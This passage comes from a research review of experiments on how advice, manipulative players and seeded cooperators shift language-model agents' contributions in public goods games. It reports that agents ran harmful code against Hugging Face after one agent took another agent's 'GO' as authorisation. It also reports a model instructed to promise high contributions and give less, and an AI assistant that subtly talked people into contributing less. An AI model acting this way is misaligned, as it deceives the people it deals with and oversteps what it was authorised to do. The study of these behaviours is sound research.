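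In some games, a suggestion appeared at the start, such as "Consider basket 6 - it has 8 A prizes!" People took the suggested basket 37% of the time, and the models took it between 62% and 99% of the time. The game picked the suggested basket at random from six, so a player who ignored suggestions would have chosen it about 17% of the time. Following the suggestion was partly reasonable, because it revealed a true prize count for free, but it could also lower earnings. GPT-4o earned 171 points in games without suggestions, about as much as people did, but no more than 159 when a suggestion came first. People's earnings hardly changed.

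Gemini 1.5 Flash and o3-mini were more easily led than people when the suggestion came before they chose a basket. When it came afterwards, they switched 13% and 15% of the time, while people switched 34% of the time. Researchers could therefore find a much smaller effect if they advise a model after it has named a contribution, and then let it revise the amount, than if they give the advice first.

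Both people and models usually accepted defaults. When the game marked one basket as the default, people chose it 88% of the time, compared with 51% when it was unmarked. The models chose the marked basket between 89% and 100% of the time. Accepting the default was usually sensible, since it was the basket with the most prizes overall, and both people and models earned more when it was marked. The models remained sensitive to nudges even when they reasoned step by step or saw examples of human play.

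All eight models are now old, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current ones, but the study by Robinson and colleagues suggests that the general tendency to follow suggestions persists in newer models.

### When there is no correct answer

Neither study can show how advice affects contributions, because their tasks had a best option and a public goods game doesn't have one in the same sense. A scam listing is a bad purchase for any honest buyer. Advice to keep one's tokens is correct if the aim is to maximize one's own earnings in a single round, but wrong if the aim is to benefit the group. A model's rating of that advice from −1 to 1 would therefore depend on whose earnings it counted.

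For the same reason, a model that follows competitive advice hasn't necessarily made a mistake. It may have had no strong preference about whose earnings to favour and adopted the adviser's. A warning to follow advice only if it's correct would give such a model little guidance.

The lack of a right answer could make advice either more or less influential. A model has less reason to reject a recommendation it can't check against a right answer, but it also has less reason to defer, because the prompt already contains the rules and payoffs. Robinson and colleagues' adviser might have known which website was safe, whereas an adviser in a one-shot public goods game has no private information except perhaps about the other players. The effects found in these studies are therefore a poor guide even to the likely size of the effect on contributions.

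Both studies also asked the models to choose between separate options. A model could accept or reject the suggested basket, but not move partway towards it. In a continuous game, a model might compromise between its own inclination and the advice.

### Advice from earlier players

Experiments with people have tested advice in public goods games. In *Social Learning and Norms in a Public Goods Experiment with Inter-Generational Advice*, Chaudhuri, Graziano and Maitra (2006) had the members of each group write advice in their own words for the next group.

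The researchers varied who learned of the advice. In the private condition, each player read only one predecessor's advice. In the public condition, everyone received the advice of the whole previous group. In the common-knowledge condition, the experimenter also read the advice aloud, so all players knew everyone else had heard it. Contributions were highest in this condition, and free-riding was less common.

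The advice mostly urged players to contribute a lot, and it made them more optimistic about what others would give. This fits conditional cooperation. A player who always gives 80% of what she expects the others to give will give 8 tokens if she expects 10. Private advice to give everything may leave her expectation unchanged, because she has no reason to think the others received the same advice. If she hears the advice read aloud to the whole group and now expects 16 tokens, she gives 12.8, even though she is no more generous than before.

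The most informative comparison is between the public and common-knowledge conditions, because players could read the same advice in both and the main difference was what they knew about one another. Hearing advice read aloud may also make it more memorable or suggest that the experimenter approves of it, so players' beliefs about one another may not be the whole explanation.

*Talking Ourselves to Efficiency* (Chaudhuri, Schotter and Sopher, 2009) used a similar design with a minimum-effort game, where everyone's earnings depend on the lowest effort in the group. Advice again worked best when everyone received it and heard it read aloud. In that game, a player who expects high effort from everyone else earns most by matching it, so beliefs alone can sustain high effort. In a public goods game, a selfish player would give nothing even if advice convinced her that others would contribute.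 The earlier public goods result therefore also depends on players being willing to contribute when others do.

An equivalent experiment with models would change only one sentence of the prompt. The advice would be the same in every condition, and the sentence would specify that only this player received it, that all players received it, or that all players received it and know that the others did. Researchers often give every agent in a group of identical copies the same prompt, but the agents lack this information unless it is in the prompt. Without it, even strong advice might not change a model's predictions of the others' behavior.

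### Advice from people and from AI

Who gives the advice also matters to people. *Chatbot or Humanaut?* (2024) compares human advice with advice from generative AI in one-shot social dilemmas. Players preferred the human advice and were more willing to pay for it. They also contributed more in public goods games and gave more in dictator games when the advice came from a person. The paper suggests this is because AI advice shows less empathy and gives players "moral wiggle room", an excuse to act selfishly.

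These findings concern people's attitudes to AI, so they don't predict whether a model would prefer human advice, but they are a reason to control the source of advice in experiments with models. If a human adviser and an AI adviser write their own messages, the messages may differ in warmth, length or recommended amount, so isolating the effect of the adviser's name requires identical messages under different names.

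The best evidence on the two directions of advice comes from Møller, Galdeman and colleagues (2026), in *AI Persuasive Framing in Collective Dilemmas*. They recruited 1,283 people to play a collective-risk game in groups of about five. In each of five rounds, each player received 10 tokens and could contribute any number of them. If the group contributed at least 6 tokens per player, everyone kept what they had left. Otherwise, there was an 80% chance that everyone lost their remaining tokens for that round.

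In most conditions, players first stated how much they would give, then chatted with an AI assistant for at least 30 seconds and could change the amount afterwards. The assistant had instructions to subtly influence them to contribute either more or less. In the selfish version, it offered justifications for giving less. The personalised versions adapted their arguments to whether a player had seemed cooperative or individualistic in an earlier questionnaire. Another group saw a fixed message in favour of contributing, and the control group chose once without any message.

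The researchers report average contributions over all rounds, from which the share of the room used follows.

| Condition | Mean contribution (of 10) | Change from control | Room used | Rounds on target (of 5) | Bonus per player |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 6.30 | – | – | 3.75 | $0.68 |
| Fixed cooperative message | 6.35 | +0.05 | 1% | 3.76 | $0.70 |
| Cooperative AI | 6.62 | +0.32 | 9% | 4.29 | $0.72 |
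| Cooperative AI, personalised | 6.57 | +0.27 | 7% | 4.20 | $0.71 |
| Selfish AI | 5.62 | −0.68 | 11% | 2.54 | $0.54 |
| Selfish AI, personalised | 5.41 | −0.89 | 14% | 2.04 | $0.49 |

The selfish assistant had a larger effect than the cooperative one, and its effect lasted throughout the game, whereas the cooperative assistant's effect faded after the first round or so. Møller and colleagues conclude that selfish behaviour may be easier to entrench, but much of the difference in effect size could have other causes.

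The selfish assistant had a larger effect than the cooperative one partly because people had more room to lower their contributions than to raise them. It moved people two to three times as far in raw tokens, but as a share of the available room the ratio was only about 1.2 without personalisation and 1.9 with it. The results by type of player fit this explanation. Among cooperative people, who probably had the most room to give less, only the selfish assistant made a difference. Among individualistic people, the personalised cooperative assistant raised contributions.

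The selfish assistant also suggested larger changes, typically giving 2 or 3 tokens less, while the cooperative one typically suggested giving 1 token more. Dividing the change from control by the suggested change gives roughly 0.3 in each direction. This calculation is crude, because the suggestions were relative to each player's first choice, not the control group's average, but it removes most of the asymmetry. An experiment in which both assistants suggest a change of 2 tokens would be a fairer comparison.

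The target could explain why the effects lasted for different lengths of time. The control group's average contribution was already slightly above the 6 tokens per player needed to reach it. Once a group has reached the target, its members have good reason to give a little less and hardly any reason to give more. One participant told the assistant that since the group had reached 31 at 8 tokens, "7 may still work and leave us at 30". An ordinary public goods game has no target beyond which contributions are wasted.

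The researchers also assigned the same assistant to everyone in a group. A player in a selfish group saw the group's total fall, and may have contributed less in later rounds because of that rather than the assistant. Earlier contributions and outcomes did influence later ones. The lasting effect may therefore combine persuasion with a reaction to the other players. Giving the assistant to only one member of each group would separate these two influences.

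People who received the selfish advice earned a smaller bonus than the control group because their groups missed the target so often. A lone player who cut her contribution in an otherwise cooperative group might have earned more, so whether advice helps a player depends on how many others receive it.

### Four ways advice could work

Even a clear effect of advice on a model's contribution would not show why the contribution changed. Advice can inform a model about the payoffs, change what it expects from the other players, lead it to defer to the adviser, or look like an instruction. How to protect an agent from manipulation depends on which explanation is right, and experimenters can test each one with a suitable control.

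Advice often contains facts that might change a model's contribution even without the recommendation. "Contribute, because everyone earns more if everyone does" combines a recommendation with a true statement about the payoffs, and a model that hadn't already derived this fact might respond to the statement alone. An experiment can test this with a control message that states the same fact without the recommendation. If both messages raise the contribution from 10 tokens to 14, the recommendation has added nothing. For competitive advice, the control message would state that each contributed token returns only 0.4 tokens to the contributor. Current reasoning models have probably already derived both facts, so an effect of the facts alone is more plausible in models that answer directly.

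A researcher can rule out a change in beliefs about the other players by fixing what those players do. For example, the researcher might tell the model that the other three players have already contributed 10 tokens each, and then give it the advice. In a one-shot game, this leaves no uncertainty about the others' contributions, so any remaining effect of the advice must have another cause. The researcher can also test the same explanation by changing only the sentence about who else received the advice, as in the experiment by Chaudhuri and colleagues.

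In a repeated game, the researcher also has to give advised and unadvised agents the same information about earlier rounds. In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, Ilami and Heydari (2026) let ten copies of a small Qwen model see some of one another's past choices but not send messages. Seeing these choices was enough to affect how they played, and in the public goods game the group did best when no agent could see any individual's choices. If advised agents saw more of the others' choices than unadvised ones did, a researcher could mistake the effect of that information for an effect of advice.

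Deference depends on the source of the advice, so researchers can test for it by attributing the same words to different sources, such as an economist, an anonymous stranger or a program that picks numbers at random. If a model follows the economist and ignores the stranger, the source's apparent expertise matters. If it moves just as far towards a number that the prompt describes as random, it isn't deferring to anyone and may be using the number as a starting point, as people often do with irrelevant figures.

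A model may also treat a message as an order or as permission, whatever its author intended. Robinson and colleagues describe an example from the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. One agent had reasoned that it should not harm real systems without authorisation. A second agent then wrote "GO" on a shared message board and set a six-minute deadline. The first agent took this as authorisation and ran the code, although the second agent had no authority to give it.

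The same confusion is likely in a public goods game if the prompt contains no guidance on what to do other than the advice. The study of pre-filled contributions supports this, since models moved further towards the default when the wording resembled an instruction. One control is to put the advice in a quoted message from a third party and state that the model is free to ignore it. Researchers can then give the same sentence as an order in the system prompt and compare the effects. If they are nearly the same, the model probably doesn't distinguish advice from orders.

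Another control uses two advisers who disagree, one urging the model to give 18 tokens and the other urging it to give 2. A model that treats every message as an instruction can't obey both and may follow whichever comes last, which swapping their order would reveal. If the model gives about its baseline amount in both orders, either the two pieces of advice cancelled out or neither had any effect. The experiment therefore also needs conditions with each adviser alone.

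## Whether other players can pull contributions up or down

An outsider with no stake in the game can influence a player only through advice. A fellow player can give advice too, but earns more if the others follow it. It can also promise a contribution and break the promise, and the amount it contributes influences the group.

Every player in a public goods game benefits when the others contribute more. With six players and a multiplier of 1.8, the MPCR is 0.3, so a player who persuades the other five to give one more token each gains 1.5 tokens. A free-rider gains as much from this as a cooperator, and their messages may look the same. The free-rider's low contribution distinguishes it from a cooperator and can also pull the others' contributions down. If six players each give 15 tokens and one of them stops contributing, each remaining player sees the average of the other five fall from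 15 tokens to 12. Players who match that average will give 3 tokens less.

### A player that promises more than it gives

In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026) tested what happens when one player tries to deceive the others. In their game, Village Commons, six agents each receive 20 tokens per round for eight rounds. They can send private messages, pledge contributions publicly, pay 2 tokens to inspect another agent and vote to impose a 5-token penalty. The researchers varied which model played the manipulator, while the other five agents always ran on the same set of cheaper models and had no stated goal.

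In one game the researchers describe in detail, the multiplier was 1.8 and the manipulator was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. Its prompt gave it the secret goal of maximising its own tokens through deception, with instructions to "Promise high contributions but give less" and to falsely accuse honest agents.

Opus began by writing to the other five players, promising to contribute 15 tokens and asking them to do the same. The table shows what followed. Earnings are calculated from average contributions and exclude inspection costs and penalties.

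| Agent | Pledge, round 1 | Contribution, round 1 | Mean contribution, all rounds | Mean shortfall from pledge | Earnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (manipulator) | 15 | 10 | 8.5 | 7.5 | 35.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 15 | 15.0 | About 0 | 29.0 |
| GPT-5 mini | 15 | 15 | 14.7 | About 0 | 29.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 15 | 15 | 15.0 | About 0 | 29.0 |
| DeepSeek's chat model | 15 | 15 | 12.8 | 2.1 | 31.2 |
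| Claude Haiku 4.5 (second copy) | 12 | 12 | 13.9 | About 0 | 30.1 |

Opus contributed 7.5 tokens a round less than it had promised. Each token it withheld would have returned only 0.3 tokens to it, so breaking its promises earned it 5.25 tokens a round, or 42 over the game, assuming the others would have contributed the same amounts anyway. Each of the other players lost 2.25 tokens a round.

The other five agents contributed 14.4 tokens on average in the first round and 14.3 over the whole game, so Opus exploited them without noticeably lowering their contributions. Its messages may even have raised those contributions, but showing this would require a matching game with an honest sixth player.

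A penalty of 5 tokens in every round would have cancelled nearly all of the gain. But no free-riding led to a public accusation, though giving 8.5 of 20 tokens may not always have counted as free-riding. In the first round, two agents paid to inspect the second copy of Haiku, which had openly pledged only 12 tokens, and just one inspected Opus. Pledging less and keeping the pledge apparently attracted more suspicion than pledging more.

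The agents also got the payoffs wrong. Opus told the group that if everyone gave 15 tokens, each would receive 27 from the pool, "a net gain of 22 per person vs. 20 from hoarding". Each player would also keep 5 tokens and so end up with 32. The correct figure would have made Opus's appeal stronger, so this was probably a mistake rather than part of the deception. Both copies of Haiku then said the gain from cooperating was 7 tokens, but it is 12. Nobody corrected either figure in that round.

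This was one of 540 games, and other models kept more of their endowments. When the prompt permitted manipulation, Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 99.7% of its endowment on average and Grok 4 kept 96%. Zaman and colleagues call this share the exploitation rate, but it measures how much an agent keeps, not whether it deceives anyone. Gemini 3 Flash fulfilled all its promises in the game above and still had a rate of 25%. How far an agent's contributions fall short of its pledges is a better measure of deception.

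The instructions about manipulation affected the exploitation rate about three times as much as telling the agent that its token balance would be rewarded. The multiplier had the smallest effect, although it ranged from 1.2 to 1.8. Even at 1.8, an agent loses 0.7 tokens on each token it contributes, unless contributing saves it from a penalty, though the researchers describe cooperation as rational at that multiplier.

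Zaman and colleagues ran the same models through five other tasks. Instructions also mattered most in the task where an assistant sorting emails had a hidden reason to bury some of them. When two agents bargained over 100 tokens, a numerical penalty for lying mattered most. In a debate, a sales conversation and a hiring-style committee, the main factor was how hard it was to succeed without manipulation. The researchers' explanation is that instructions and incentives matter most when a model can mislead others about its own actions, while difficulty matters most when it has to misrepresent facts.

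A model's rank in one task was a poor predictor of its rank in another. Among the first five tasks, the average rank correlation was 0.055, and between Village Commons and the debate it was −0.60. But with only six models, a correlation must reach about ±0.89 to be clearly distinguishable from chance. A model that exploits others in a public goods game won't necessarily mislead a customer, but these figures are too uncertain to show that it is less likely to do so.

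### Earlier experiments with free-riders

Two older experiments placed an agent that never contributed among ordinary ones, with opposite results. *How Far Are We on the Decision-Making of LLMs?* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) used groups of ten GPT-3.5 agents, with 20 tokens a round, a multiplier of 2 and 20 rounds. *Generative Agent-Based Models for Complex Systems Research* (Lu, Aleta and colleagues, 2024), a review of such experiments, reports that the other agents raised their contributions to compensate when the researchers introduced a free-rider.

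GPT-3.5 may not have been compensating for the free-rider when it contributed more, since its contributions also rose over time in the ordinary game. Huang and colleagues found that the model gave similar amounts even when contributions returned nothing, and they took this as a sign that it did not understand the rules. In the same benchmark, Gemini 1.5 Pro contributed nothing in the ordinary game, so a free-rider could not have lowered its contributions.

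*Evolving AI Collectives to Enhance Human Diversity and Enable Self-Regulation* (2024) describes the other experiment, which used Claude 2.1, an early Anthropic model. Ten agents first talked freely and formed a social network. Pairs of agents then received 100 dollars each and chose how much to put into a shared pot. Some pairs were close contacts, and others came from separate parts of the network.

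Lu and colleagues report in their summary that when one agent gave nothing, the agents directly connected to it contributed significantly less in later rounds. Those agents' other contacts also gave less, but the reduction was smaller. Conditional cooperation would produce this pattern if each agent cut its contribution by less than its partner had. If each cut were half the previous one, a 40-dollar cut by one agent would lead its neighbour to give 20 dollars less and the neighbour's next partner to give 10 dollars less.

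Both models are now obsolete. Claude 2.1's response is probably the better guide to current models, since most of the current models in Affonso's comparison cooperated much less after an opponent defected.

### Players that always contribute

If a free-rider can lower contributions, a player that always gives may be able to raise them. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents*, using groups of ten in which zero, one or two players were simple programs that gave everything in every round. The other players were agents running on GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash or DeepSeek-V3.

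Each player started with 10 tokens, the multiplier was 3 and the game lasted ten rounds. Half of the groups saw each player's contribution, and the other half saw only the average. Half knew when the game would end, while the rest were told it would continue indefinitely. Three runs of every combination gave 108 sessions and 972 agents, not counting the programmed cooperators.

Without cooperators, the agents started by giving about 55% of their tokens, and the share fell by an estimated 3.1 percentage points a round. One cooperator slowed the decline to 0.2 points a round, and two turned it into a rise of 1.2 points. These estimates use DeepSeek-V3 as the reference model. Gemini's contributions had a more positive trend, while GPT-4.1's started higher than the others' but fell faster without cooperators. Showing everyone's contributions had about the same effect as adding one cooperator.

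Hu and colleagues conclude that this gain came from strategic compliance, and that the agents had not adopted a norm of cooperation. Part of their argument rests on the agents' predictions of what the others would give. Let $c$ be an agent's own contribution share, $A$ the average share of its nine fellow players and $E$ its prediction of that average. Then

$$c = A + (E - A) + (c - E)$$

The second term is the error in the prediction, and the third is how much more or less the agent gives than it expects of others. With two cooperators in the group, the second term fell by 5.0 percentage points and the third by 4.1. The researchers interpret the fall in the second term as pessimism and the fall in the third as free-riding on the cooperators' generosity, which they describe as a deterioration in moral preference.

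But most or all of the combined fall of 9.1 points follows from arithmetic. If a group contains $k$ programmed cooperators and the ordinary agents give an average share of $\bar{c}$, the ordinary agents' contributions differ from those of their fellow players by an average of

$$\bar{c} - \bar{A} = -\frac{k(1 - \bar{c})}{9}$$

The difference is zero with no cooperators and −8.9 points with two cooperators and an average share of 60%. The gap therefore opens even if the ordinary agents are as willing to give as before, because some of their fellow players give everything. Only how the total divides between the two terms is informative, and that is weak evidence of a change in preferences. An agent that always gives 80% of what it expects from others falls 10 points short when it expects 50% and 12 points short when it expects 60%, even though its preferences are the same.

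The researchers also counted words in the agents' reasoning. Words about risk appeared 0.83 times per 100 characters in groups with no cooperators and 0.80 times in groups with two. Such a small difference can be statistically significant in a large sample, but it hardly shows that the cooperators freed the agents from worrying about risk.

The rules of the game may also explain the higher contributions. Agents kept their wealth from one round to the next, and each contribution was a share of that wealth. A contributed token returned 0.3 tokens at once and made the other nine players 2.7 tokens richer in total. If those players always gave half of their wealth, the contributor would get back another 0.41 tokens in the next round and 0.75 in the round after that, or about 1.45 in total. A selfish player could therefore profit from contributing while at least two more rounds remained. Programmed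 cooperators made this return safer because they were certain to keep giving.

To see whether the gain lasted, Hu and colleagues moved every agent to a single round with "9 new strangers" and no programmed cooperators. Each agent kept only its final summary of its beliefs. Agents that had played with cooperators gave no more on average than those that had not. Contributions depended much more on the model than on the agent's experience. DeepSeek-V3 gave about 4.1 of 10 tokens, Gemini gave much more, and GPT-4.1 gave very little.

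This is good evidence that playing with cooperators did not make the agents more generous in general. Some effect may still have carried over without showing up, because a single round removes the strategic reason to contribute. GPT-4.1, for example, gives almost nothing in one-shot games, so a one-round test could miss an effect that would appear in a new ten-round game. The agents also had no reason to expect strangers to behave like their old group.

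GPT-4.1 was the one exception. When it had played in public with two cooperators, it tended to give more than it expected of others, and it also gave more in the new setting. Hu and colleagues attribute this to approval seeking and say that the model returned to self-interest once nobody was watching, but their own test found that agents from this condition remained more cooperative. The exception comes from only six sessions and is one of many combinations they examined, so it may be due to chance.

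### Players trained to persuade

The programmed cooperators influenced the others only by example. In *You Only Align Once*, Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained agents to argue for cooperation as well. They call these seed agents because cooperation is meant to spread from a few of them to the rest.

Their main experiment used the Red-Black Game, in which two teams of five play ten rounds. In each round, the members of a team argued one after another and then voted on whether the team would cooperate or defect. Each team gained 3 points if both cooperated and lost 3 if both defected. If only one defected, it gained 6 and the other lost 6. Three of the rounds counted for more, and the last counted the most, at ten times the usual points.

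To make a seed, Hsing and colleagues had Kimi-K2, a large open model, play 10,000 games while arguing for cooperation. They kept the examples in which it cooperated and gave reasons based on collective welfare, and used them to train Qwen3-14B, a much smaller model. One seed among four ordinary copies of Qwen raised the cooperation rate from 24.8% to 62.2% in scenarios not included in the training. A team of five seeds reached 95.6%. Five copies trained on general reasoning cooperated only 31% of the time, so the content of the training mattered.

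The team's rate includes the seed's own vote, but the ordinary agents changed their votes too. With one seed in the team, 61 votes moved towards cooperation after the discussion and 28 moved away from it.

The researchers also tested seeds that could announce their vote but not argue for it. With one seed, cooperation fell from 62% to 38%, which suggests that the arguments mattered. With three or four silent seeds, cooperation was 50%, even though the seeds held a majority of the votes and should have been able to make their team cooperate every time. This figure may be the average of a team that always cooperated and a team that always defected, which would also explain why the two teams' combined payoff was exactly zero. If so, silencing the seeds affected the opposing team's choices as well as those of their own teammates.

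Persuasion could also reduce cooperation. The researchers trained a seed to argue for defection and placed it among copies of Llama-3.1-8B. Cooperation fell from 62% to 13%, about 79% of the largest possible fall. One cooperative Qwen seed had raised cooperation among Llama agents from about 65% to 92%, about 77% of the largest possible rise. The effects were therefore similar relative to the room for change, although the two seeds were not otherwise matched.

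Hsing and colleagues also ran a public goods game with continuous contributions and no team vote. In this game they measured only the ordinary agents' contributions, which makes it a cleaner test of influence.

| Seeds in the group | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agents' contribution | 58.5 | 65.8 | 69.5 | 71.8 | 73.4 |

If these figures are percentages of the endowment, the first seed raised contributions by 7.3 percentage points and the fourth by only 1.6. The experiment with silent seeds used the binary game, so we can't use it to work out how much of this rise came from the seeds' arguments and how much from their contributions.

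Some of the seeds' influence in the Red-Black Game lasted after they left. Once teams had reached a high level of cooperation, the researchers replaced the seeds with ordinary agents. Cooperation fell from 92.6% to 64.3% when one seed was replaced, and from 100% to 82.5% when three were. It barely fell when the game was framed as a story about a pandemic or AI safety, but fell more steeply when the game had no story.

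The remaining cooperation was still well above the 24.8% in teams that never had a seed. But that comparison is too favourable, because the researchers removed seeds only from teams that were already cooperating, and the tests included some of the training scenarios. The agents could also still see the results of earlier rounds, and Hsing and colleagues acknowledge that the agents may have kept cooperating because of this record rather than an adopted norm.

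### Changed disposition or compliance

An agent may contribute more because its disposition has changed, or because it complies while others are watching. The seeds themselves show clear evidence of a changed disposition. Hsing and colleagues tested them in Sugarscape, a simulation in which 100 agents gather and trade two resources to survive. Even when every agent was told to exploit the others, agents trained as seeds completed 91.5% of their trades, compared with 21.6% for untrained agents. Training had changed the model's weights, the numerical values that determine how the model responds.

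Playing with cooperators does not change an ordinary agent's weights. Its disposition can change only in the sense that text in its prompts, such as a summary of its beliefs, makes it more cooperative when the cooperators are absent.

Another Sugarscape test comes close to measuring this, because it includes trades between two ordinary agents, without a seed. Late in the simulation, 17.9% of these trades succeeded when the population had no seeds, 9.7% when a fifth were seeds and 55.3% when half were. The last figure suggests that the seeds' influence can spread beyond their own trades. But many agents had starved by then, so the survivors may have been better at trading from the start.

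Ordinary agents may also be conditional cooperators, who return to their usual amount among strangers. This third explanation fits most of their results better than the other two, and it requires neither a new disposition nor an audience. It would explain why contributions rose alongside Hu and colleagues' programmed cooperators even when players could see only the group average, and why the increase did not carry over.

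The strategy method could distinguish a changed disposition from conditional cooperation. Suppose that, before the game, an agent says it will give 5 tokens if the others average 5, and 8 if they average 10. If it gives the same answers after playing with cooperators, any rise from 5 to 8 during the game was a response to the others' higher contributions. If it now says it will give 7 tokens when the others average 5, it has become more willing to contribute. Repeating the questions in a fresh game, with and without the agent's summary of its experience, would show whether the change depends on the summary.

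Testing for compliance requires changing who can see the agent's contribution while keeping everything else the same. Hu and colleagues' public condition exposed each agent's contribution but also showed it what each of the others gave, and that information could have raised contributions. A better experiment would show every agent the same individual contributions but tell some agents that their own will remain secret. If those agents gave less from the first round, before they could react to anyone else, the likely reason would be that they believed no one could see their contributions.

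## Whether continuous contributions are harder to manipulate than binary choices

Some of the largest effects in the experiments so far come from binary games. Bullet points lowered GPT-5.2's cooperation in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma by 75 percentage points. One possible reason is that a player who has to give everything or nothing can't make a small change. A player who finds competitive advice only partly convincing might cut its contribution from 12 tokens to 9 in a continuous game, but in a binary game it must either disregard the advice or keep all 20 tokens.

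Continuous contributions are not necessarily harder to manipulate than binary choices, because having only two options can also protect a contribution. If advice only slightly weakens a player's strong inclination to give, the player will still give everything because it can't give slightly less.

### A threshold model

A simple model shows when each effect is larger. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not a description of any real language model. Let $m$ be a player's inclination to contribute, from 0 to 1. In the continuous game, the player contributes that share of its endowment. In the binary game, random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 shifts the inclination up or down, and the player cooperates if the result exceeds 0.5. The probability of cooperating is then

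$$P = \Phi\left(\frac{m - 0.5}{0.1}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. Suppose that competitive advice lowers $m$ by 0.15.

| Inclination before advice | After advice | Fall in continuous contribution | Binary cooperation before | After | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.05 | 15 points | 0.1% | 0% | 0.1 points |
| 0.40 | 0.25 | 15 points | 16% | 1% | 15 points |
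| 0.55 | 0.40 | 15 points | 69% | 16% | 53 points |
| 0.65 | 0.50 | 15 points | 93% | 50% | 43 points |
| 0.75 | 0.60 | 15 points | 99% | 84% | 15 points |
| 0.90 | 0.75 | 15 points | Almost 100% | 99% | 0.6 points |

If a player starts at 0.55, manipulation does considerably less damage in the continuous game. If the player starts at 0.90, the continuous contribution still falls by 15 points, while binary cooperation barely changes. With these numbers, the binary game is easier to manipulate only if the player's initial inclination is between about 0.40 and 0.75.

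If players' inclinations are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the average contribution falls by almost the same amount in both games, about 15 points in the binary game and 14 in the continuous one. The fall is slightly smaller in the continuous game because players who start near zero have little left to cut. In the binary game, the fall comes mainly from players near the threshold.

With less noise, advice in the binary game tends to have either very little effect or a very large one. When the standard deviation is 0.02, the same advice lowers cooperation from 99% to nearly zero for a player who starts at 0.55. When it is 0.3, cooperation falls from 57% to 37%, and this 20-point drop isn't much worse than the 15-point drop in the continuous game. Researchers often set a model's temperature to zero to make its answers reproducible, which could make a binary choice look either unaffected by advice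 or extremely easy to manipulate.

The same is true of advice to cooperate. If it raises a free-rider's inclination to cooperate from 0.10 to 0.25, the continuous contribution rises by 15 points, but binary cooperation rises by less than one. A binary choice can therefore protect a generous player from bad advice, but it can also keep good advice from having much effect on a selfish one.

### Small cuts and repeated advice

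A partial cut may do more harm in a repeated game than its size suggests, because the other players are less likely to notice it. In a group of four, if one player cuts its contribution by 3 tokens, each of the others sees the average contribution of the other three fall by 1 token. If the player switches from 20 tokens to none, that average falls by almost 7. In Zaman and colleagues' game, the manipulator gave an average of 8.5 of its 20 tokens, and no player publicly accused it.

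The effects of repeated advice can also add up. Suppose a player starts with an inclination of 0.90 and receives the same advice before every round, and each message lowers its inclination by 0.15. Its continuous contribution falls from 18 tokens to 15, 12, 9 and 6. In the binary game, its probability of cooperating is 99% after the first message and 84% after the second, but drops to 31% after the third and 2% after the fourth. A test with a single message would suggest that advice barely affects this player's binary choice.

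It is not known whether real models behave this way. A model that has already seen the advice may ignore it the second time, or its contributions may drift back towards the baseline.

In an ordinary public goods game with a multiplier of 1.6, each withheld token lowers the group's total payoff by 0.6 tokens, whether one player withholds 20 or four players withhold 5 each. In the example that starts at 0.55, the advice lowers the total by 1.8 tokens per advised player in the continuous game and by about 6.4 in the binary one. In games with a target, however, a few small cuts can make the whole group miss it.

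### When players with many options still choose all or nothing

The threshold model assumes that a player who can compromise will do so, but a player who maximises its earnings in a linear game has no reason to compromise. Each token it contributes changes its earnings by the same amount, so its best contribution is either nothing or its whole endowment.

The same applies to a player who cares about others. With four players and an MPCR of 0.4, contributing a token costs the contributor 0.6 tokens and gives the other three 1.2 tokens in total. If the player values each token the others earn at a fraction $w$ of one of its own, it should contribute everything when $w$ is above 0.5 and nothing when it is below. Advice that lowered $w$ from 0.55 to 0.45 would cut its contribution from 20 tokens to zero, even though it could choose any amount in between. A continuous choice therefore limits the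 effect of advice only for players who don't optimise so strictly.

Some recent models switch abruptly in a way that suggests this kind of calculation, though the evidence comes from a binary game. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told nine models how similar the other player's decision-making was to their own, on a scale from 0% to 100%. A selfish player may gain by cooperating if it expects the other to do the same, as with Long and Teplica's supposed copies.

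In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, all models except GPT-4o almost always defected when the prompt did not mention similarity. As the similarity score rose from 0% to 100%, six models went from never cooperating to always cooperating, reaching full cooperation at scores between 60% and 80%. DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and Gemma 4 31B switched sharply, while Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.20 changed over several steps. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, its highest rate, but never at 100%. With ten answers per score, small differences between the models are not reliable.

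Many of the models treated the score as the probability that the other player would copy their choice, and assumed that it would otherwise defect. Applied to the linear game above, this reasoning also leads to all or nothing. If each of the other three players matches a contribution with probability $b$ and otherwise gives nothing, a contribution of $c$ tokens changes the player's expected earnings by

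$$c\,\bigl[0.4(1 + 3b) - 1\bigr]$$

The bracket is negative when $b$ is below 0.5 and positive when it is above. The size of the contribution only scales the gain or loss, so a model that reasons this way would switch from contributing 0 tokens to contributing 20 as the score passed 50%.

Even uninformative messages affected some models' choices. Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 and one of the Qwen models sometimes cooperated when told only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. Gemini and Claude also responded to scores that represented random noise. A similarity score is a claim about the other player, not advice, but these results show that very little text can change a binary choice.

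Kundu and colleagues also tested a public goods game, in which similarity induced much less cooperation. They attribute this to the number of players. That game was also binary, so it didn't test partial contributions. In their traveller's dilemma, each player names one of several prices, and the lower price determines what both receive. Players therefore have more than two options, but the payoffs also differ from those of the public goods game, so comparing the two games can't isolate the effect of having more options.

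The models in *CoopEval* also mostly defected with certainty, even though they could have stated a probability. They might compromise more without a stated goal.

### Models that played both kinds of game

The closest comparison comes from *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, 2025), in which nine models played a binary Prisoner's Dilemma and a continuous public goods game, both with two players. The prompts gave the models no goal. Each game had a neutral version and three with a moral context: two partners who had agreed to report their earnings truthfully, two AI companies that could violate users' privacy, and two manufacturers choosing whether to make a product environmentally safe. The opponent either always cooperated or always defected, and in some games a player whose earnings fell too low was eliminated.

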